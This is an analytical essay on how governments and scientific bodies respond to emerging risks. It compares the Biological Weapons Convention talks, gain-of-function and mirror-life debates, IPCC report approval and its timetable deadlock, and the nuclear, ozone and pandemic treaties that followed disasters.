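The group was supposed to adopt its final report in December 2025. When that session closed, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the text. They added a session in February 2026, which raised the share of text with at least informal agreement from about 60% to 75%, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). That share was 93.5% by the end of the August session.

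This figure makes the report look closer to completion than it is. It includes passages that delegates accepted only in informal talks, and even formal agreement on a passage lapses if the whole report fails. If the draft is still about as long as the 33-page version of December 2025, the text not yet accepted comes to only about two pages. But in February the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned that this text might be the hardest part. One dispute concerns trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains.

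The text on verification is also modest. In August delegates settled nearly all of a list of subjects that future discussions on verification might cover, but they have not agreed on whether every measure would have to be legally binding. Even if the negotiations fully succeeded, the treaty would gain a scientific body, an assistance body and more talks about verification, but no inspectors.

The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, saying that technology, particularly artificial intelligence, was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The UN's disarmament research institute has made a similar case. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava,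 2026) calls for new measures to cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and equipment.

If the session succeeds, a review conference in 2027 will consider the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

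### Did the ban fail?

The case against the Biological Weapons Convention is that its own parties have violated it. The Soviet Union did so on a vast scale from the day the treaty came into force, and the other parties never formally found it in violation. Lawfare argues that Russia is still breaking the treaty and that this erodes the other parties' trust. South Africa was a party when its government began a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s.

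Against this, Guthrie argues that the treaty helped to keep biological weapons from spreading as feared. There is some support for this. Governments that cheated had to hide it, and a hidden weapon cannot deter an enemy. Secrecy also meant that neighbours saw no arms race to join. Leitenberg adds that virtually nothing spread to other countries from the Soviet programme after it broke up, although Western funding for converting the laboratories was part of the reason.

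The rival explanation is that armies did not want biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. Nixon gave up the American programme more than two years before the treaty was signed, so the treaty cannot have caused the largest act of disarmament in the record. But this explanation does not fit the Soviet Union, whose generals wanted the weapons enough to build dozens of sites and lie to their own leaders about them.

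The treaty probably helped keep the number of weapons programmes small by making them shameful, but it failed as a warning system. The important warnings came from an accident, emigrants and defectors, and governments that received them had to act alone or not at all. A treaty that works through shame is also poorly suited to dealing with people who do dangerous work openly and believe it will save lives.

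### The influenza experiments of 2011

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had similar results. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Both teams said they wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic.

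Their work is an example of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such research is harmless. The dispute is about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The pathogen might escape, or somebody might copy the method. The BWC did not settle the dispute, since it permits work with a peaceful purpose.

| Date | Who acted | Step | Time since the announcement | Who had to comply |
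|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | US biosecurity advisory board | Asked journals to leave out key details | 3 months | Nobody |
| January 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Paused the work for 60 days, later extended to a year | 4 months | The volunteers |
| February 2012 | WHO consultation | Favoured publication in full, after a delay | 5 months | Nobody |
| October 2014 | US government | Stopped new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | 3 years | Scientists with federal money |
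| December 2017 | US health department | Ended the funding pause and required a special review | 6 years | Applicants for the department's money |
| September 2022 | WHO | Published a framework on managing risks in the life sciences | 11 years | Nobody |
| May 2025 | US President | Halted federal funding for "dangerous" work until new rules were ready | Almost 14 years | Scientists with federal money |

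The researchers acted faster than any government, partly because they needed nobody's permission. They also had an interest in the outcome, since a voluntary pause could head off a compulsory one. Both lead scientists were among the 22 participants in the WHO's consultation, most of whom knew more about influenza than about security. That meeting concluded that health agencies needed the findings to recognize dangerous strains in birds. The American board reviewed revised papers in March 2012 and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both within three months.

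Only the Dutch government used legal force at this stage. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, and then granted one. An old law on trade in dangerous goods gave one ministry a power over publication that the WHO has never had.

The American funding pause of 2014 followed a different kind of warning, a series of laboratory accidents. That summer, federal laboratories admitted to mishandling live anthrax and a dangerous strain of influenza, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Because these were well-run institutions, the risk of escape became harder to dismiss.

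The main disagreement is still over how large the risk is. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus had a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a chance of between about 1% and almost 10% of starting one. Fouchier replied with an estimate many orders of magnitude lower, because his laboratory had far stronger protections than the laboratories whose accident records Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

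Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance of millions of deaths would justify stopping almost any research programme, while Fouchier's figure would justify stopping none. Neither side can test its estimate, because a pandemic from such a laboratory would be a single event and the absence of one proves little. The benefits are just as uncertain. Supporters say the experiments guide vaccine planning and surveillance, while critics think safer methods would provide most of the same knowledge.

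American rules have since changed with each administration. The review process that the health department introduced in 2017 covered only the department's own grants, and officials referred only a handful of projects to it. In May 2024 the White House published broader rules for all federal funders, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace them within 120 days and ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. By then the unresolved argument over whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan had made the technical question of how to regulate this research a partisan one.

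The WHO's 2022 framework covers the whole field, from laboratory safety to the ethics of publishing, and advises governments, funders, universities and journals on their roles. It is voluntary, and the WHO does not check whether anyone follows it. The framework came eleven years after the first papers, probably because no international body had authority over laboratories and few governments wanted one to have it. The delay can't be blamed on weak signals, because the researchers had announced the danger themselves. The United States could act because it paid for much of the research, but its orders don't apply to scientists funded by the Chinese government or a private company.

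### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Such an organism, they wrote, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They asked scientists not to try to build one, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

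Some signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal, which gave the warning more weight than a complaint from outsiders would have had. The signatories also published a technical report of about 300 pages, so critics could check the reasoning. The evidence is indirect because nobody can test how an immune system would respond to a bacterium that does not exist.

Scientists took up the warning within weeks. In February 2025, participants in a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for early genetic engineering fifty years before, called on others not to create mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on the subject in June, as did the University of Manchester in September. The quickest international response came from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its International Bioethics Committee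 recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, within about a year of the warning, whereas the WHO took eleven years to produce general guidance after the influenza papers. However, the committee's recommendation is not binding, and independent experts can recommend a moratorium much more easily than governments can agree to one.

Agreement was also easier in 2024 because there was no existing industry and nobody had made a mirror bacterium. In 2011, by contrast, two laboratories had finished papers and careers at stake. Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line. Chemists already make single mirror-image molecules, some of which could become drugs that last longer in the body. The 2024 group wants that work to continue, but some chemists fear that a ban on organisms would gradually spread to the molecules. A limit that allows the molecules but not the finished cell has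 to fall at some step between them, and each of those steps has uses of its own.

The BWC already forbids making a mirror organism as a weapon, because it covers biological agents of any origin, but it does not restrict peaceful research on one. It also has no permanent body to assess new science, as Guterres reminded delegates on 7 December (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The scientific body in the Working Group's draft would be the first able to warn the parties that a line of research was becoming dangerous, but a single objection could still block its creation.

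## Does scientific consensus move governments? The climate record

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are still arguing about whether to create a scientific body. Governments have had one for climate change, the IPCC, since 1988, and they approve its main conclusions themselves. Defenders of this method think government approval delays the IPCC's warnings but makes them hard to ignore, which, if true, may justify the delay.

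### How a report reaches approval

The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions took four and a half years. Governments agreed on its outline in October 2009, and the IPCC chose about 235 authors the next year. Experts reviewed a first draft in 2012, and experts and governments reviewed a second in 2013. The reviews produced about 38,000 comments. Governments received the final draft in December 2013, and their delegates met the authors in Berlin the following April to approve the summary. Approval took only about four months, and writing and review took the rest.

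Delegates work through the summary on a screen, one sentence at a time, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. If nobody asks to speak, the sentence stands. If somebody objects, the authors explain the evidence or suggest other wording. When a few delegations remain unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall. A wider dispute goes to a contact group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, delegates can record the disagreement or agree to delete the sentence.

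Authors have some power too, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another 2014 summary, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day.

The authors did worse in Berlin, in a dispute about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. Their chapter on international agreements said the protocol had done little to reduce global emissions. Some countries had not ratified it, some had missed their targets, and the limits covered only part of the world economy. Governments were then negotiating Kyoto's successor, and several did not want this judgment in the summary. The approved sentence says only that the protocol "offers lessons" on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness.

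Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the section's text. In some cases only one or two countries had objected. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the report, denied that it had become a summary "by policymakers" but regretted the lack of agreement on past climate policies. The full finding stayed in the chapter, which governments do not edit.

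Cuts on this scale are unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that summaries usually grew by 17% to 53% between the final draft and the approved text. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which consensus failed. In one summary tracked throughout the process, most revisions came before the delegates met and mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. Approval therefore does little damage to most findings about the climate, and the most damage to findings about which countries are responsible and which policies have worked.

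### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may also tone down a warning before any delegate sees it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. This theory predicts that most forecasting errors will be underestimates, whereas a simple fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions.

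Brysse and colleagues collected several examples. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections up to then included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observations showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than models had predicted. The IPCC could have used the models with a caveat, tried several rougher estimates, or presented its figure as a probable minimum. Instead it assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant for the rest of the century. This gave a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, with a note about what the figure left out. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated rises of as much as two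 metres.

Scientists had reason to fear overstating a danger. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected and the hole did not form. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for understating a danger. In terms of the cost-loss rule, scientists expected more blame for a false alarm than for a miss, so they waited for more evidence.

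The theory fits poorly understood dangers better than well-understood ones. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias in temperature projections, and later tests of sea level projections have found both overestimates and underestimates. Brysse and colleagues also counted the rapid growth of carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s as an underestimate, but that growth later slowed. They acknowledge that they had few comparisons and that physical causes could explain some of the misses.

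The bias can also be corrected. In its 2021 summary, the IPCC said that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Governments approved that sentence fourteen years after the IPCC left fast-moving ice out of its main range of projections. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about such unlikely outcomes, because they cause the largest losses.

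### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known error overstated how fast glaciers would melt. The Asia chapter of its 2007 report said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. A simple calculation should have raised doubts, because a glacier 100 metres thick that loses a metre a year would last a century, and many glaciers in the region are thicker.

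The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article quoting an Indian glaciologist. The date, 2035, probably began as a misprint of 2350. A 1996 study had estimated that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC chapter gave the same two areas for the Himalaya alone, with the date 2035.

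One reviewer had pointed out that the glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, but the passage stayed essentially unchanged. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper that disputed the claim, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after governments approved the report's summary.

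The claim was not in that summary, so delegates never debated it line by line. They might have caught it if they had, since a government had already questioned it. But the IPCC could hardly approve thousands of pages that way.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its August 2010 report concluded that the assessment process had been successful overall but needed stronger management and checks. The IPCC then made several changes:

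- It adopted a procedure for correcting errors in published reports.
- It set up an executive committee to act between the sessions of governments.
- It introduced a policy on conflicts of interest.
- It tightened its guidance on unpublished sources, on review editors, who check that authors respond to comments, and on describing uncertainty.

The IPCC did not adopt every recommendation. The council had wanted an executive director to run the secretariat and some people from outside climate science on the executive committee, and the IPCC has neither. No later mistake has caused a comparable scandal, but that is weak evidence that the new checks work, because such mistakes were already rare.

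The two failures drew very different responses. One exaggerated paragraph in a regional chapter led to an outside investigation, while leaving fast ice loss out of the main sea-level range led mostly to criticism in scientific journals. Scientists who noticed the difference would have had another reason to choose the less dramatic figure.

### Reports, treaties and emissions

Governments have approved steadily firmer statements that people are warming the planet. The table pairs each assessment with the main international step that followed. Emissions figures are Global Carbon Project estimates of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in the year of that step, rounded to the nearest half billion tonnes.

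| Assessment | Finding on human influence | Next main step | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | 22.5 |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 24.5 |
| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming | Kyoto takes effect without the United States, 2005 | 29.5 |
| 2007 | Very likely the main cause | Copenhagen Accord, not binding, 2009 | 31.5 |
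| 2013–14 | Extremely likely the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 35.5 |
| 2021–23 | "Unequivocal" | First global stocktake, 2023 | 37.5 |

Governments did not make stronger climate commitments as the evidence improved. They signed their first climate treaty before the IPCC could clearly detect human influence on the climate, and they accepted binding limits when it could say only that the influence was discernible. The Paris Agreement followed much firmer findings but lets each country set its own target. This record counts against the view that weak signals cause most of the delay, and it fits Barrett's finding that broad treaties survive when they require little of their members.

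National interests were visible from the start. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the IPCC's summaries, describes the 1990 session that finished the first assessment. The American delegation wanted the uncertainty emphasized, and the Soviet Union wanted the text to mention possible benefits for farming. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with most delegates shouting at each other at the front of the hall. The UN still opened treaty negotiations that December, about four months after the report.

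In 1995 delegates argued for a long time over how to describe human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible". The fossil fuel industry then attacked the scientist who had led the relevant chapter. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States rejected it in 2001. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal from climate bodies, domestic opposition centred on the exemption of countries such as China and India. More certainty about warming would not have removed that objection.

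The Paris Agreement has a clearer link to the science. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that analysts credit the 2013–14 assessment with informing the agreement's goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C. The more ambitious 1.5°C goal came largely from pressure by small island states. Governments also influenced the science by inviting the IPCC, in Paris, to study 1.5°C. The resulting 2018 report made it a central subject of both research and negotiation.

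Emissions have continued to rise, reaching about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. They grew by about 2% a year between 1992 and 2015, and by about 0.7% a year over the following decade. In October 2026 a UN report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C was no longer feasible, according to Inside Climate News.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The latest dispute is over when the reports should appear. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. Many governments want its three main reports, on climate science, impacts and cutting emissions, ready for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake. This review of collective progress, held every five years, will next conclude at a summit in late 2028. Others want at least one of the reports to come later.

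Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries support the earlier dates, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted them, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). The opponents argue that a rushed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from developing countries. The concern has some basis, since small delegations would have to review three long reports in a few months, and the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025. But many of the poorest countries want the earlier dates, so the division is not simply between rich and poor.

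Governments on the two sides have spent nearly three years arguing over a schedule difference of about ten months. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options left after the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. All four would deliver the climate science report in April or May 2028. The report on cutting emissions would come out in September 2028 under the fastest option and in July 2029 under the slowest.

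Those ten months matter because a report that misses the 2028 stocktake would have to wait until 2033 for the next one. India points out that even the faster options would miss the end of the stocktake's technical phase in June 2028. Reports in September could still come just in time to inform the summit itself.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that it was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the timetable. Delegates also failed to agree on a budget, because they thought some spending plans would favour one schedule over another. On 4 December an online session approved part of the 2027 budget and put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the budget a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on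 climate science, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's upbeat press release was "misleading", because work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

More than 30 African governments had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would hamper their delegates, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Skea had said in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. The postponement to March has therefore probably given the slower camp what it wanted, although governments did not decide in its favour.

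The deadlock began in January 2024, a year before President Trump returned to office, so the American withdrawal did not cause it, though it worsened the funding shortage. His memorandum of 7 January 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. It defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits.

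In practice, the United States had already stopped taking part in the IPCC. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC session for the first time since 1988, and NASA ended its contract to run the support office for the group on cutting emissions. The United States had provided roughly $67 million, about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. The government nominated no authors, but the authors include 55 people from American institutions, and universities and charities are paying for some of their travel.

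The climate talks that the IPCC serves are also struggling. *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the November 2026 summit ended without a final cover decision, the usual statement of what governments have agreed.

### Shared ownership or a veto

Supporters of approval say it gives governments "ownership" of the findings, so that they cannot reopen the science when they negotiate. Some evidence supports this. The decision that ended the first stocktake in 2023 repeated the IPCC's figure for limiting warming to 1.5°C, a 43% cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030. Negotiators could take that number from an approved text instead of arguing about it again.

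But approval binds governments only loosely. When governments approved the 2018 report on 1.5°C, the United States stated for the record that approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At that year's climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report, although all four had taken part in the approval process.

Some influential findings never went through line-by-line approval. According to a box in a 2007 chapter, developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% between 1990 and 2020 to keep warming to about 2°C. Negotiators discussed the range at a summit in Bali that year but did not adopt it as binding targets. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the range when it ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25%. Later summit decisions had repeated the scientists' figure, so the court could also point to political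 agreement.

The strongest evidence for the veto argument is the material that governments remove during approval. The 2014 summary lost its judgment of the Kyoto Protocol while governments were designing a replacement. Governments can also block a whole summary. In October 2025 they failed to agree on one for the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook*, which uses a similar procedure, and the scientists published the full report without it in December. That report will be a useful comparison once it becomes clear how widely governments use it.

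The two arguments concern different kinds of finding. Approval has made nearly every government a party to the unwelcome conclusion that people are warming the planet, and it did not stop the wording from becoming stronger. But when the text covers who should do what, and by when, approval gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken or delay it. De Pryck cites researchers who would move the most controversial political questions to separate processes outside governments' control. This would keep the benefit of approval for the physical science, but governments could more easily ignore the separate reports.

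### Estimating the effect

Nobody can observe a world without the IPCC, so estimates of its effect rely on indirect comparisons. The simplest compares actual emissions with the earlier trend. If emissions had kept growing by 2% a year after 2015, they would have reached about 43 billion tonnes in 2025, some 5 billion more than the actual total. That gap is a rough upper limit on what the Paris Agreement, and the reports behind it, could have achieved by then. Much of the gap has other causes: solar power became cheap, heavy industry in China grew more slowly and many power stations switched from coal to gas.

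Every government received the same climate reports at the same time, so the reports cannot explain why Britain's fossil emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while China's have grown about fivefold. That difference comes mostly from the countries' incomes, industries and politics. The reports may still have pushed both countries in the same direction, but this comparison could not detect that.

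A third approach is to trace one report's influence on a single decision. Days after the IPCC published its 2018 report on 1.5°C, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. They recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. The report clearly affected the timing and level of the target, but Britain was ready to respond because it already had a climate law, an advisory body and falling emissions.

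These comparisons suggest that the IPCC has had more influence on the targets governments choose than on how quickly they meet them. The UN opened treaty talks about four months after the first report, yet global emissions were still rising 35 years later. Finishing every assessment a year or two sooner could have removed only a small part of that delay.

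## Do disasters produce international agreements?

Governments responded slowly to six climate assessments over about 35 years, and many people conclude that governments respond to disasters, not to reports. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA during the Chernobyl disaster, told The National that "progress and reform is often possible only after very dramatic, painful moments". People who hold this view about newer dangers hope for a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster or demonstration that makes a larger future danger credible. The view implies that governments rarely make binding agreements without a shock and usually make them after one.

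### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant measured unusually high radiation. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), reports reached the institute at about 10 a.m. that day and its task force met half an hour later. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation.

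When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, no general treaty obliged a country to tell others about a nuclear accident. The IAEA's Board met in special session and asked for two treaties, one on notification and one on emergency help. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, finishing by mid-August. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention came into force 31 days later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

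The drafters were quick because much of the text already existed. The IAEA had circulated model agreements on emergency help in 1967 and issued voluntary guidelines on help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so they mainly had to turn advice into obligations. They finished the drafts before the Soviet Union gave its full account of what had gone wrong inside the reactor on 25 August.

The conventions also required little. A country that has an accident must immediately tell any state that might be affected what happened, when and where. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five recognized nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily. According to the IAEA (1998), nobody had formally invoked the notification convention by 1998, so its first twelve years did not show whether a secretive government would obey it. The assistance convention was used more, starting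 with a radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987.

Neither treaty made reactors safer. According to the IAEA's record of the September session, Norway's delegate said the goal must be a world in which nobody needed to use the new conventions. Governments began serious work on that goal only in 1991. On 17 June 1994, representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, describes it as the first treaty to deal directly with the safety of power plants. The convention commits members to report on their own plants about every three years and to discuss one another's reports, and it leaves responsibility for safety with each country.

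Governments agreed within five months of the Chernobyl accident to warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents, but took just over eight years to agree on a mild treaty on reactor safety. A warning costs a government little, while international rules on its power stations could cost it billions.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The two other famous reactor accidents did not lead to a comparable treaty. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened their rules, and other countries reviewed their emergency plans and operator training. In 1982 the IAEA began sending expert teams to plants whose governments invited them. Because no radiation crossed a border, most governments treated the accident as an American problem.

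Three Mile Island may still have contributed to the later agreements. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, compared several shocks and the agreements that followed them. It points out that the American nuclear industry responded to the accident by setting up its own inspection body, in which plants judged one another's performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world formed an association on the same model.

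Fukushima fits less well with the idea that disasters produce treaties. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Japanese plant on 11 March 2011, three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people fled. Like Chernobyl, the accident has the top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, wanted to make outside safety reviews compulsory and to inspect a tenth of the world's plants within three years. Diplomats told Energy Daily that pressure, most notably from the United States, had weakened these proposals. The plan that members endorsed that September (IAEA 2011) was voluntary.

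Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter standards for plant design and construction. According to the IAEA, the members could not agree on the amendment at a conference on 9 February 2015 and adopted a declaration of principles instead. Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, reports that the United States and Russia had opposed the change. The declaration supports refitting old plants, but it is not international law.

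Opponents said that an amendment would spend years in national parliaments and distract countries from improving safety now. Their concern about delay was reasonable. After the attacks of September 2001, governments agreed to strengthen the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. They adopted that amendment in July 2005, as the Japan Economic Foundation notes, but it did not take effect until 2016. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said that many countries opposed the Fukushima-era amendment because they feared the cost of refitting older plants. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves doubt about what happened at Fukushima.

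### The ozone layer

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In the early 1970s the chemist Paul Crutzen and others warned that nitrogen from human activities could destroy the layer, according to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021). In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a greater danger, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then used in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits for about a decade.

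In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Journalists soon called this the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

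The Vienna Convention cannot have been a response to the ozone hole, because governments signed it before the hole was reported. People disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol was. *The Option Space* describes the hole as the warning shot that gave governments a sense of urgency. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) presents the protocol as a response to the warnings of the 1970s, and its subtitle calls the response "immediate". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, supported the second view in his memoir of the talks. He wrote that the negotiators relied on global forecasts because scientists could not yet say whether CFCs had caused the hole.

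Thirteen years is not an immediate response, and Mégie (2006) contrasts the emergence of the problem in the early 1970s with rules that came only in the mid-1980s. Benedick's account does not rule out an effect on voters and ministers, who had seen the pictures from Antarctica. Governments agreed in the protocol to halve the use of CFCs while the hole was still unexplained. The best evidence for the hole's influence comes from later, once scientists had explained it. Measurements in late 1987 and a scientific review in March 1988 linked CFCs to the loss of ozone, and the largest producer, DuPont, announced within days that it would stop making them. European ministers accepted a complete phase-out a year later, and in 1990 the protocol's members agreed to end production by 2000.

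Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the ozone problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

The Option Space argues that DuPont, the main opponent of regulating CFCs, became a supporter because it already had profitable substitutes. But in 1986 DuPont said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. The Montreal Protocol helped create the market for the substitutes that made the treaty affordable.

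Two other features kept countries in the protocol. Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside it, which Barrett credits with deterring free-riding. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Members can also speed up cuts to chemicals already listed without ratifying the treaty again, which avoids the delay that worried opponents of the Swiss amendment. Countries have now phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990.

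### After SARS and COVID-19

The SARS outbreak, which China reported late and the WHO contained in 2003, helped to finish a stalled reform of the International Health Regulations. The World Health Assembly had asked for new regulations in 1995. It adopted them in May 2005, less than two years after the outbreak ended, and they took effect in June 2007. They needed no ratification, because health regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time.

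The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to a new emergency programme and a contingency fund at the WHO, but no new binding rules. COVID-19 led to two sets of binding rules. In March 2021 political leaders from every region called for a pandemic treaty, according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). The Assembly agreed that December to negotiate one, and work also began on amending the health regulations. Members adopted the amendments at the Assembly that opened in May 2024. The amendments added the "pandemic emergency" tier and took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them.

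The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens (WHO, 2026), and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The annex covers what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, which laboratories elsewhere need to develop tests and vaccines. Countries where outbreaks tend to start want a guaranteed share of those products, because richer countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Negotiators have worked on the terms since July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. The WHO declared the Ebola emergency in Central Africa that same month, but members still did not reach a deal. They unanimously backed more talks, according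 to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

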